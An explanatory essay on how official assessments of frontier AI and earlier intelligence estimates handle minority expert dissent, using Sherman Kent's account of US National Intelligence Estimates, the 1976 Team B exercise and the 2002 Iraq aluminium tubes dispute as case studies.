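# How governments weigh minority expert dissent when they assess frontier AI

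## How an official assessment is made and where dissent enters it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several governments now try to judge what these models can do, and what the next ones will do, before they decide on export rules, security measures or duties for developers. The experts they consult disagree, for instance about how far a test result applies in the real world. Whoever writes the official assessment has to decide how to handle a view that most of the experts reject.

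Intelligence services have faced this problem for decades, and the United States has documented at length how it handles it. A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the coordinated written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on one question, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon. General Walter Bedell Smith started the series in 1950 as Director of Central Intelligence, the official who then ran the CIA and presided over the other agencies. Since 2005 the Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) oversees all the agencies, including the CIA, has been responsible for the estimates. Sherman Kent, who worked from 1950 to 1967 in the CIA office that drafted them, described how the procedure worked in its first decades in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (1976).

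### From the question to the printed page

An estimate usually begins with a request from a senior official, a military commander or the chair of a congressional committee. A national intelligence officer, the senior specialist for a region or subject, then circulates a paper called the terms of reference. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, this paper sets the key questions, drafting responsibilities and timetable. The terms can leave out a disagreement without anyone having rejected it. If they ask whether a foreign laboratory will match the best American model within two years, an analyst who thinks that a much weaker model could already do serious harm has no place to raise that concern. The agencies may comment on the terms, and this is the best time for them to object.

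One or more analysts write the draft. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes a 2004 internal review that found the drafters are usually the people whose earlier papers the estimate draws on, and that estimates include little outside opinion. A view missing from those papers is therefore likely to be missing from the draft, and whoever holds it must argue for including it later. How much chance they get to do so depends on the timetable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* reports that before 2002 an urgent estimate took two to three weeks and a normal one four to eight. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months.

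Agency representatives then meet to go through the text, and most of the bargaining over dissent happens at this stage. In Kent's day, a small objection often led to a change of wording that everyone could accept. The chairman considered how much the point mattered, how hard the objector would cling to it, and whether the objector would take it to his chief. If the disagreement was substantive, the chairman was supposed to hold his ground and make the objector state a dissent. Kent conceded that some crisp sentences became vaguer to keep other possible dissenters on board. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, who supervised the estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, later told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down.

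Both the majority and the dissenter can gain from a vague sentence that blurs their disagreement. Kent noted that a footnote was the last place a dissenting representative wanted to end up. He might prefer to have half of his point in the main text, in softer words, than all of it in a footnote. But readers of the vague sentence are not told that there were two sides.

Kent valued recorded dissent, meaning disagreement printed in the assessment itself. Without it, he argued, either the agencies would negotiate a disputed estimate down to platitudes, or the Director would force his text on them until they stopped cooperating. A footnote lets the main text take a clear position, even one that is clearly wrong, and puts the competing view beside it.

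An NIE is the Director's own estimate, so the other agencies cannot outvote him, though he cannot make them agree with him. Kent recalled occasions when about three agencies agreed among themselves and claimed that their view, as the majority view, belonged in the text. The Board of National Estimates, which ran the sessions for the Director, refused. The rule produced an odd case in 1956, when every other agency disagreed with the then Director, Allen Dulles, about how Arab states would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. Dulles did not want to put all their views in a footnote, and he could not dissent from his own paper, so he gave the majority view one paragraph and his own view the next.

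The conclusions, now called key judgments, go at the front of the assessment, and a busy reader may stop there. Kent described a dissenter who had written a footnote of several hundred words to a passage on the Soviet military and wanted it repeated in full under the matching conclusion. The chairman objected that the footnote might be as long as all the conclusions together. The dissenter had to settle for a short version at the front with a reference to the full footnote inside, so anyone who read only the front pages saw that he disagreed but missed his reasons.

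Finally, the heads of the agencies meet as the National Intelligence Board, chaired by the Director, and approve the text. According to a CIA description of the process, every agency has the right to dissent from all or part of an estimate. The statute is weaker, calling for "alternate views" only when the National Intelligence Council, which manages the estimates under the Director, considers them appropriate. An objection not raised at any of these stages can still be made through private channels. Kent's example is an Air Force general who interrupted a briefing to tell President Eisenhower that he disagreed with an estimate. Eisenhower asked why no footnote recorded the disagreement, and had the paper withdrawn and coordinated again. Nobody outside Air Force intelligence took up the general's view, and it went into a footnote.

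Dissent can also be lost at publication, because outsiders normally see a declassified summary at most. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the public version of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons reduced disputes between whole agencies to "most analysts assess" and omitted a box of confidence levels.

### Probability words and confidence levels

Loose wording can hide a disagreement even from the people who agreed to it. In March 1951 an estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent asked the board members responsible for the phrase what odds they had in mind. One said about 80 to 20 in favour of an attack, another said 20 to 80, and the rest fell in between. Kent and a colleague then drew up a table that tied words to numbers, with "probable" meaning 75 per cent, give or take about 12. He spent years urging it on colleagues who cared more about style,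 whom he called the poets.

US analysts now have a table of this kind in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment in the Cabinet Office.

| Directive 203 | British yardstick |
|---|---|
| almost no chance: 1–5% | remote chance: 0–5% |
| very unlikely: 5–20% | highly unlikely: 10–20% |
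| unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 25–35% |
| roughly even chance: 45–55% | realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| likely: 55–80% | likely or probable: 55–75% |
| very likely: 80–95% | highly likely: 80–90% |
| almost certain: 95–99% | almost certain: 95–100% |

The probability bands are wide enough that some dissent doesn't show in the wording. If one agency puts an event at 56 per cent and another puts it at 79 per cent, both can sign a sentence that calls it likely.

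A confidence level (low, moderate or high) rates how good the basis for a judgment is, not how likely the judgment is to be true. The probability that a fair coin lands heads is 50 per cent, and confidence in that figure is high because nobody expects to learn anything that would change it. Analysts might put the probability that a new AI model can break into a well-defended network without help at 70 per cent, based on a single test that the model's developer ran on a practice network. They should call this "likely" but assign it low confidence, because a second test could move the figure to 30 or 95 per cent. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

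Experts can dissent from either the probability or the basis for it. An expert who says the practice network was too easy is objecting to the basis, and the assessment should then at least claim less confidence. Another might accept the test but still think the probability should be 30 per cent.

### What the rules require

The American standards date from 2007. The Director revised them in 2015 and approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Two provisions of Directive 203 bear directly on dissent. Under the first, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have great consequences. Under the second, significant differences of judgment, such as a split between two agencies, should be "fully considered and brought to the attention of customers" (the officials who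 read the product). The directive also provides for an ombuds to whom analysts can complain in confidence about bias or political pressure.

The U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* after the failure of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct alternative analysis, commonly called "red-team analysis", "as appropriate", on the information and conclusions in intelligence products.

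These rules put a dissent in front of the reader, but Section 1017 doesn't require anyone to answer a red team's objections, and Directive 203 gives no guidance on how far an estimate should shift when the dissenting agency knows the subject best. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the commission that examined the Iraq failure warned that vague language can conceal a dissenting agency's greater expertise. Such an agency is a specialist minority, meaning a smaller group that disagrees with the majority and knows more about the disputed point.

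Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in the Cabinet Office, seats senior officials from the policy departments beside the heads of the intelligence agencies, whereas the American procedure, as the CIA describes it, keeps policymakers out of analysis and coordination. The British committee works towards one text that all its members accept, and by custom it prints no footnotes naming a dissenting agency, so any doubt has to be expressed in the wording. A minister may therefore learn that a judgment is shaky without learning who thinks so, or how well that person knows the subject. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction advised the agencies to reconsider how their assessments express minority hypotheses and uncertainty, but did not recommend a particular convention.

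### Two things called a red team

The section 1017 red team is an analytic red team, a group that challenges an assessment or reasons as an adversary would. A devil's advocate is similar, a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing judgment, whatever they themselves believe. Whether devil's advocates do any good is disputed. AI developers use "red-teaming" differently, to mean adversarial testing of a model to find what harmful or unexpected things it can do. Testers might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and then report what they found. An analytic red team would challenge that report, asking whether a week was long enough and whether the explanation would help anyone without a laboratory. A government can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a model when it has tested the model extensively but has had no one challenge the results.

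### Who assesses frontier AI

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on set tasks under stated conditions. It often gets access before release and publishes some of its results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests American models under agreements with their developers and has published evaluations of Chinese ones. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, issues guidance on securing AI systems and keeps most of its other work on them secret. National intelligence offices such as ODNI write about AI as one threat among many, in secret estimates and public annual assessments. The international panels mostly review research by others and run no tests of their own. The International AI Safety Report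 draws on a large group of experts, the United Nations has a scientific panel that produces summaries for governments, and the European Union has one that advises its AI regulator and can alert it to risks. Of these bodies, only the American intelligence agencies come under Directive 203.

### Four senses of "weight"

Suppose a twelve-member panel concludes that a new model is unlikely to help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, but the two virologists on the panel disagree. Saying that the virologists' view carried weight could mean several things.

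1. The panel recorded the dissent, in a footnote or an annex.
2. The panel lowered its stated confidence, say from high to moderate, and left "unlikely" standing.
3. The panel moved its estimate, say from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance".
4. The government did something different, for example by asking the developer to delay the release.

Recording a dissent, changing the assessment's text and influencing policy are separate things, and one can happen without the others. Kent's footnotes recorded dissent but normally left the main text unchanged. Compromises over wording during coordination change the main text but leave no record of who wanted the change. A government may also guard against an outcome it has assessed as unlikely, if the outcome would be bad enough. It may also ignore both the majority and the minority view. A 2004 review quoted by the Congressional Research Service found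 that, with few exceptions, National Intelligence Estimates had not carried great weight in policy deliberations.

### Why AI is an awkward subject for this machinery

Kent was sure that the disputes he sat through were about judgment, and he could not remember one in which some of the parties lacked access to the relevant evidence. Governments assessing frontier AI cannot safely assume such equal access. Private developers hold the models, the training records and most of the test results, and they know what their unreleased models can do. Government testers see only part of this. An engineer at one of these companies who disagrees with an official estimate may therefore know something that the estimators do not, and her employer's confidentiality rules may stop her from showing it to them. Intelligence agencies are used to having more information than outside experts. The Congressional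 Research Service considers National Intelligence Estimates most valuable where the agencies have sensitive sources and outside experts know little.

The people who know most also have a stake in the answer. Kent met this problem in the late 1950s, when the Air Force dissented from estimates that the Soviet Union would enlarge its heavy bomber force only modestly. The Air Force itself wanted a large fleet of B-52s at the time. Kent found some such footnotes hard to believe, but he did not attribute them all to self-interest, because officers who had grown up equating their service with the nation's safety believed what they wrote. Employees of AI developers are in much the same position. A forecast of rapid progress helps their company raise money, and an assurance that a model is harmless helps sell it, but either may be sincere and correct. An assessor has reason to give their views more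 weight because of what they know and less because of whom they work for. Academics and former employees can speak more freely, but academics have seldom seen the evidence, and what a former employee knows may be out of date by the time an estimate reaches its readers if it takes six to eight months, as Kent's big military papers did.

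## Team B, 1976: a rival team of outside experts

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist at the University of Chicago, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. His charge had some basis. The 1964 estimate found no reason to believe that Moscow wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles, but by 1970 the Soviet Union had more of them. His accusation helped bring about the best-known American trial of competitive analysis, in which two teams write rival assessments from the same evidence. The team of outside experts became known as Team B.

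### How the outsiders got in

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, pressed for a competitive analysis of Soviet strategic forces. On 8 August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, handed President Ford a letter proposing one. Henry Kissinger had warned Ford that morning that the board was overdoing the subject a bit, but agreed that the estimates could be better, according to the notes in the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

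William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, doubted that an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies could. With the unanimous support of the agency heads, he proposed that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. He also disputed Anderson's criticisms of the 1974 estimate in a letter released with the CIA's *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975).

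The 1974 estimate was probably too high, not too low as the board suspected. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructs the Soviet programme from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The American estimate had projected about 7,000 to 14,000 warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners wanted 6,200 to 6,500. The agencies had guessed too low in the 1960s, and nobody in Washington could check whether they were now guessing too high.

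Ford dismissed Colby in November 1975 and replaced him with George H. W. Bush. The board found weaknesses in the newer estimate too, and in April 1976 it repeated its request. This time George Carver, a senior aide to Bush at the agency, drafted the ground rules as a letter for the board to sign and asked Bush for permission to send it. Bush approved, writing on Carver's note, "let her fly!! OK".

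### Three panels, one of them chosen for its views

The exercise had three B Teams, one each on Soviet low-altitude air defence, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. Members of the advisory board helped pick all three teams. Team A consisted of the civilian and military analysts who were already writing that year's regular estimate.

"Team B" usually refers to the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA has since declassified, says the members were chosen from among analysts "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did. Their mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. It did not require them to say whether that case was the most likely account.

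Pipes had some say in the membership. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that on 18 August he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official who had been warning in print that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Nitze joined as an adviser, as did Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency.

The panel had twelve weeks, which its members conceded was too short. They worked from the same classified material as Team A, with some gaps. The Navy tightly controlled much of the evidence on Soviet anti-submarine research, for instance, and the panel wrote its chapter on that subject without the intelligence gathered since 1974.

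Once the three panels had drafts, the two sides held three formal meetings. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) found real give-and-take on the technical questions but little on Soviet objectives. It faulted the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" outsiders. Pipes's report is dated 1 December 1976, and the official estimate followed on 21 December, according to the list in *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*.

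### The assumption that Team B attacked

Most of the evidence behind the estimates came from satellites and listening devices. It showed what weapons the Soviet Union had but very little about what its leaders wanted them for. An analyst can't interpret a weapons programme without some idea of its purpose. Pipes's panel argued that the drafters had therefore relied on an unexamined assumption that Soviet leaders, like Americans, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, useful only as a threat. The panel called this mirror-imaging. An analyst who made this assumption might see Moscow harden its command posts, build shelters and improve its missiles, explain each step separately as a precaution, and miss the pattern.

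The panel judged that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The complaint about method was fair. Even the Senate committee, which criticized the panel harshly, agreed that the official discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. But the panel moved quickly from showing that an assumption was unexamined to concluding that its opposite was true, which did not follow. For example, when the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in May 1976, the panel took this as further proof that the military had an almost absolute first call on Soviet resources. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense and also a critic of the official estimates, had read the revision differently. He told Ford that the agencies had underestimated Soviet effort and overestimated Soviet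 efficiency, and that the size of the Soviet forces was unchanged. An economy that needs twice the money to build the same missiles is a weaker competitor than it had seemed, but the panel still wrote of a "large and expanding" Soviet national product.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, later argued that Pipes's panel had used evidence about how Soviet commanders meant to fight if war came to judge whether Soviet leaders were willing to risk one. Almost everyone agreed that Soviet military doctrine was offensive, but the evidence about the leaders' willingness to risk war pointed to great caution.

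The Soviet records support Betts's distinction. Podvig found that Soviet engineers put most of their effort into missiles and command systems that would still work after an American attack, and that Moscow dropped a guided warhead that would have made a first strike more feasible. He found no sign that a first strike was an objective. His documents come largely from one official's collection, and he does not claim that Soviet intentions were benign. But the officers American researchers interviewed in the early 1990s gave the same account.

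### Specific claims and later evidence

The agencies disagreed over whether the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, could threaten the United States. Most estimated its combat radius without refuelling at about 2,800 nautical miles, but a new CIA analysis put it between 1,850 and 2,100. Pipes's panel replied that the figure hardly mattered because the aircraft carried refuelling probes. The panel acknowledged that the Soviet air force had no sizeable tanker fleet and that the bomber's bases and practice flights suggested targets in Europe and China. It still forecast "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", but the Soviet Union had 235 that year.

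The dispute over missile accuracy mainly involved the technical panel. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the agencies believed that the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads could do no better than about 470 metres. The panel challenged this, and estimates issued after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres. According to Soviet records, the true figure was 650 to 700 metres. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's power to destroy a hardened silo varies with the inverse square of that radius. The revision from 470 to 400 metres therefore raised the estimate of each warhead's power by almost 40 per cent, when the correct figure would have roughly halved it.

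Podvig considers that revision minor in itself. It had large consequences because American intelligence went on to estimate that the next versions of these missiles, which began flight tests in 1977, were accurate to within 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners expected 350 to 400. In 1978 the agencies projected that a Soviet attack ten years later might leave no more than 17 of the 1,000 American silo-based missiles. Podvig calculates that even in 1991 the Soviet force barely had the capability that American estimates had given it a decade earlier.

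This result is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's verdict that the technical panels were the most rewarding part of the exercise. The committee judged only procedure and declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, objected that nobody can rate two opposing arguments without asking which is true. The missile accuracy debate supports his objection but not Team B, because the committee thought the debate was well conducted, yet it moved the estimate further from the truth.

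The panel did better on the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that could be launched from a vehicle. The SS-16 shared two stages and its launch equipment with the shorter-range SS-20, so adding a third stage to the SS-20 would give it intercontinental range. The official estimates suggested that the SS-16 force would stay small. Pipes's panel expected the programme to continue at a fast pace and warned of hidden components. The Soviet Union did plan to have about 260 SS-16s by 1985, but it found the missile unsatisfactory and agreed in arms control talks to eliminate it.

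### How much weight the dissent received

Team B, Pipes's panel, recorded its dissent unusually fully, in a 55-page report of its own. Kent's dissenters had fought for a prominent place on the page.

The dissent also changed the estimate, though how much is disputed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called incorrect a December 1976 press report's claim that Team B had turned the official judgment around "180 degrees". The agencies' 1975 estimate, written before the panel existed, had already raised the possibility that Moscow wanted superiority. Podvig nevertheless credits the panel with influencing later estimates of Soviet intentions, including one that described the Soviet goal as to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". That wording is firm, whereas an attack on unexamined assumptions would more naturally have led the agencies to claim less confidence about Soviet motives,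 whichever view they favored.

Team B influenced policy mostly through politics. Fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could threaten America's land-based missiles, helped justify the MX and Trident II missiles and later the Strategic Defense Initiative. Team B was one of many contributors to that fear. Another was the Committee on the Present Danger, a lobby group to which several Team B members had ties. In 1983, a presidential commission dismissed the idea of a disarming Soviet attack.

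### The argument over the exercise

The Senate committee accepted that outsiders should review the estimates, but objected mainly that the choice of members had predetermined the result on Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the competition a camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the Defense Department already had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department, and that every agency could record a dissent.

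Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the board had deliberately chosen only people who had disagreed with past estimates, because it wanted to know why those estimates had misled their readers. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 would have used sceptics of the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Wallop dismissed the agencies' existing arrangements for dissent because they had for years confined the gloomier views to "little footnotes".

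Hart also objected to including worst cases in a document that should give the Director's best judgment of what was likely. The chapter on anti-submarine research shows how worst cases and likely ones can merge. Pipes's panel reasonably complained that the official estimate forecast ten years of Soviet failure on thin evidence, and that the probability of success was not zero. It then found the absence of a deployed Soviet system "difficult to understand" and suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one, a kind of reasoning that can lead analysts to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of danger.

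An account of the panel's conclusions was leaked to the *New York Times* on 26 December 1976, and the committee could not establish who leaked it. Bush, who had approved the experiment, concluded that the approach was easy to manipulate for purposes other than accuracy.

Pipes continued to defend the panel. His *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986) presented the episode as part of the American turn away from mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side is safe as long as it can destroy the other in retaliation. In 2003 he said that the panel had addressed only whether Soviet nuclear strategy differed from America's, and that later evidence had completely vindicated it. This defence covers Soviet doctrine but not the weapons forecasts, which fill much of the report. The introduction to the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) also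 sides with the panel on method and argues that faults such as viewing each weapons programme in isolation still distort American assessments.

Moynihan had proposed judging any such arrangement by how well it predicted events. He thought the official estimates had failed this test. Team B's forecasts of Soviet weapons also failed it. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian at the Brookings Institution, observed that Team B's corrections to the official figures always increased the estimated threat.

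### Design choices for a rival team

Moynihan was right that a team of people who agree with the estimate will find little wrong with it. But dissenters chosen for their conclusions look for errors in one direction. Wohlstetter had complained of underestimates, so the board recruited people who expected underestimates, at a time when the projections of Soviet warheads were already too high. A second outside panel, of people who thought the estimates alarmist, would have challenged those projections. The Senate committee preferred a single panel representing the whole range of opinion. That is fairer than what happened in 1976, but such a panel might produce the hedged consensus that Wallop complained of.

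The wording of a rival team's task matters about as much as its membership. A team told to find out whether a good case exists will usually find one. If it must also state how probable its view is and what evidence would count against it, it has to admit when its case is merely possible. Anyone could check the forecast of 500 bombers in 1984, but no outcome could disprove a claim that a probability is "not zero".

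Both teams should also answer the same question. The board and Bush had agreed that the outsiders would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. But the objectives panel spent much of its effort criticising estimates from earlier years, so officials received an estimate and a critique instead of two answers they could compare.

The two sides also need people of comparable standing, or readers will learn only who debates better. The exchange has to stay private until both sides have replied, because after a leak, analysts seem to have given in to pressure if they change their minds and to be defending their agency if they don't.

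## The aluminium tubes, 2002: specialists outvoted on Iraq

In early 2001, according to a New York Times investigation, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes of a very hard aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely to become the casings of small artillery rockets.

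The specialists were right about the tubes. They worked inside the government and, unlike Team B, had not been picked for their opinions. Their dissent appeared in the official estimate of October 2002, but most agencies still judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no such programme.

The fullest account of the dispute is the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of the 2005 report by a commission that President George W. Bush appointed, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former governor Charles Robb. The commission found that an earlier mistake had shaped how analysts read the evidence. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War a few months later, they discovered a hidden programme that was much further along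 than they had thought. International inspections ended in 1998, and by December 2000 the agencies had still seen no major step towards a new programme. Once the tubes were discovered, analysts who were determined not to underestimate Iraq again could cite them as evidence of one.

### Rotors or rocket casings

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube called a rotor, fast enough to separate the slightly lighter uranium that a bomb needs from the rest. One machine enriches very little, so a weapons programme needs thousands. The rotor has to be wide enough to let the gas flow properly, and its walls must be strong without being too thick. The requirements for a rocket casing are less strict. All the American agencies agreed that Iraq could build centrifuges from these tubes, but they disagreed about whether it intended to.

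Exports of the alloy, 7075-T6, were controlled because it could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) treated it as a sign of a nuclear purpose. But rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had used the same alloy. So had Iraq, in an 81-millimetre rocket called the Nasser 81, as it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1996. The tubes Iraq wanted had exactly the same dimensions as the ones in that rocket, including wall thickness. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a British Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler, added that Iraq had declared a stock of well over 50,000 such tubes in 1996 and that its rocket plant had already used almost twice as many.

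The tubes were too narrow to make efficient centrifuge rotors. Oak Ridge, one of the Energy Department's laboratories, found that enriching uranium with them was possible but far from ideal. Before 1991 Iraq had built a prototype centrifuge with a carbon-fibre rotor that did four to five times as much separating. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 working centrifuges with the aluminium tubes to make one bomb a year. It was looking for enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country pursuing a bomb had ever run that many.

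The argument over the tubes' walls was more even. The Energy Department thought they were too thick for centrifuge rotors. The CIA replied that Iraq had built centrifuges with thicker aluminium rotors before the Gulf War, and that the tubes nearly matched an early design named after the engineer Gernot Zippe. CIA analysts reasoned that Iraq would use an old aluminium design because it had managed no other kind without much foreign help. The Energy Department answered that one of the CIA's two models, the Beams centrifuge, had never enriched uranium beyond a pilot plant, and that the best version of Zippe's design needed thinner walls.

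The CIA hired a contractor to test whether the tubes could withstand spinning. A first test reached 60,000 revolutions per minute, which the October estimate described as only a rough indication. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that its contractors had confused failures of the test equipment with failures of the tubes. The contractors then supplied corrected data, which in the CIA's view showed that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department didn't accept the correction. A former senior intelligence official told the WMD Commission that the tests had inflamed the dispute.

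The best evidence for the CIA's view was how precisely Iraq wanted the tubes made. Butler's committee reported a consensus among rocket experts that steel would have suited a rocket casing better and that a rocket did not need such fine tolerances. But the precision didn't fit centrifuges well either. To use the tubes as rotors, Iraq would have had to shorten them and machine metal off the inside and outside, which would have wasted the precision it had specified. The Energy Department attributed the tight tolerances to inexperienced engineers, who often specify more precision than they need when they copy a foreign product. Iraq's rocket was a copy of the Italian Medusa. According to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, engineers outside the CIA made the same argument before the war.

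After the invasion, Iraqis gave the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, explanations that supported the view that the tubes were for rockets. They said their rockets had been landing inaccurately, and engineers under pressure from a demanding boss had tightened the specifications without working out the cause. They also said Iraq had asked for a protective surface coating (anodising) and careful shipping because earlier tubes had corroded in storage, and pits in the metal had sometimes caused misfires. The group still found some details that were not fully explained. Just before the war, for instance, Iraq was accepting cruder home-made tubes for the same rocket while still trying to buy precise ones abroad.

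The tubes' price was weak evidence from the start. The October estimate treated Iraq's willingness to pay up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for the same tube without the tight tolerances.

### Two groups of specialists

Like the Energy Department, the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center had special knowledge. It employed the government's recognised experts on conventional weapons such as rockets. In September 2002 its analysts judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be rocket casings, because the walls were too thick and the tolerances too tight. This made the CIA more confident. In one paper, the CIA acknowledged that "some" in the intelligence agencies thought the tubes were more likely meant for rockets, but it cited the Army experts' judgement against that view.

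Deferring to each group on its own subject would therefore not have settled the matter, since an official would have learned that the tubes made poor centrifuge rotors and poor rocket casings. The dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Energy Department had published in August 2001, could have settled most of it. The Army center's two main rocket analysts later said that they had not known the dimensions and had not received the department's report. The WMD Commission thought they should have looked harder. It also criticised the CIA, where an officer had suggested tracking down the specifications of the Italian rocket. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

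The Energy Department's main ally was the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small agency that serves American diplomats. The bureau relied on the Energy Department for engineering, so their two votes on the tubes rested largely on one technical analysis. But the bureau added its own observations that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that suggested another use, and had shown little of the secrecy that analysts expected of a nuclear purchase. The IAEA also found the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges.

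At the meeting to coordinate the estimate, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, sided with the CIA and DIA on the tubes. The agencies divided differently on the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

| Agency | Likely use of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
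| CIA and DIA | centrifuges | yes |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | centrifuges | yes |
| Energy Department | rockets | yes |
| State Department bureau | rockets | no compelling case |

### Where the dissent stood in the estimate

The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) opens its key judgments with Iraq's weapons as a whole. It says that Iraq, if left unchecked, "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade", and a note in brackets refers readers to the State Department bureau's alternative view. It soon attributes the claim that Iraq is rebuilding its nuclear programme to "most agencies". Later in the key judgments, it describes the tubes, together with Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other equipment, as "compelling evidence" of a new enrichment effort.

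The Energy Department's dissent follows in one bracketed sentence of 22 words. The department agrees that the rebuilding is under way but thinks the tubes "probably are not part of the program". The sentence gives no reasons and no sign that this department knows more about centrifuges than the others. The State Department bureau has about 300 words at the end of the key judgments and more in an annex on page 84. In the front pages, the Energy Department's technical judgment that the tubes were "poorly suited" to centrifuges appears only in the bureau's summary of it.

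This was better treatment than Kent's dissenter got when he had to leave his reasons inside the document. The bureau also made clear what it disputed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means to build them. It wrote that Iraq might be pursuing a full programme, but that the evidence was inadequate to support that judgment, so it refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb.

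The majority held its nuclear judgment with only moderate confidence, although the WMD Commission does not attribute that rating to the dissent. All the agencies agreed in the key judgments that about 25,000 centrifuges made from such tubes could produce enough uranium for roughly two bombs a year. The calculation is sound but has no bearing on what Iraq planned to do. According to the commission, agreement that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges led many CIA and DIA analysts to believe they had evidence of a new programme.

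### How the Energy Department weakened its own objection

Only the State Department bureau dissented from the wider judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department objected to the tube evidence but voted with the majority, which made its objection look like a technical dispute that didn't affect the conclusion. A busy official could reasonably skip the argument about wall thickness if the best-informed critics of the tube evidence still agreed with the wider judgment.

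But the majority's case depended mainly on the tubes. The other evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, brought some of its nuclear scientists back together, and put up buildings at a suspect site. All the equipment had civilian or other military uses, and there was no evidence that Iraq had obtained it. The magnets were probably for missiles. The estimate's drafters also wrongly believed that many of the staff at the planned magnet factory came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme.

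The Energy Department also relied on reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency gave these reports significant weight, and the State Department bureau called them "highly dubious" in its annex. They turned out to rest on forged documents. Expertise in rotor design doesn't particularly help someone judge whether a contract from Niger is genuine, and the department was less careful here than the generalists.

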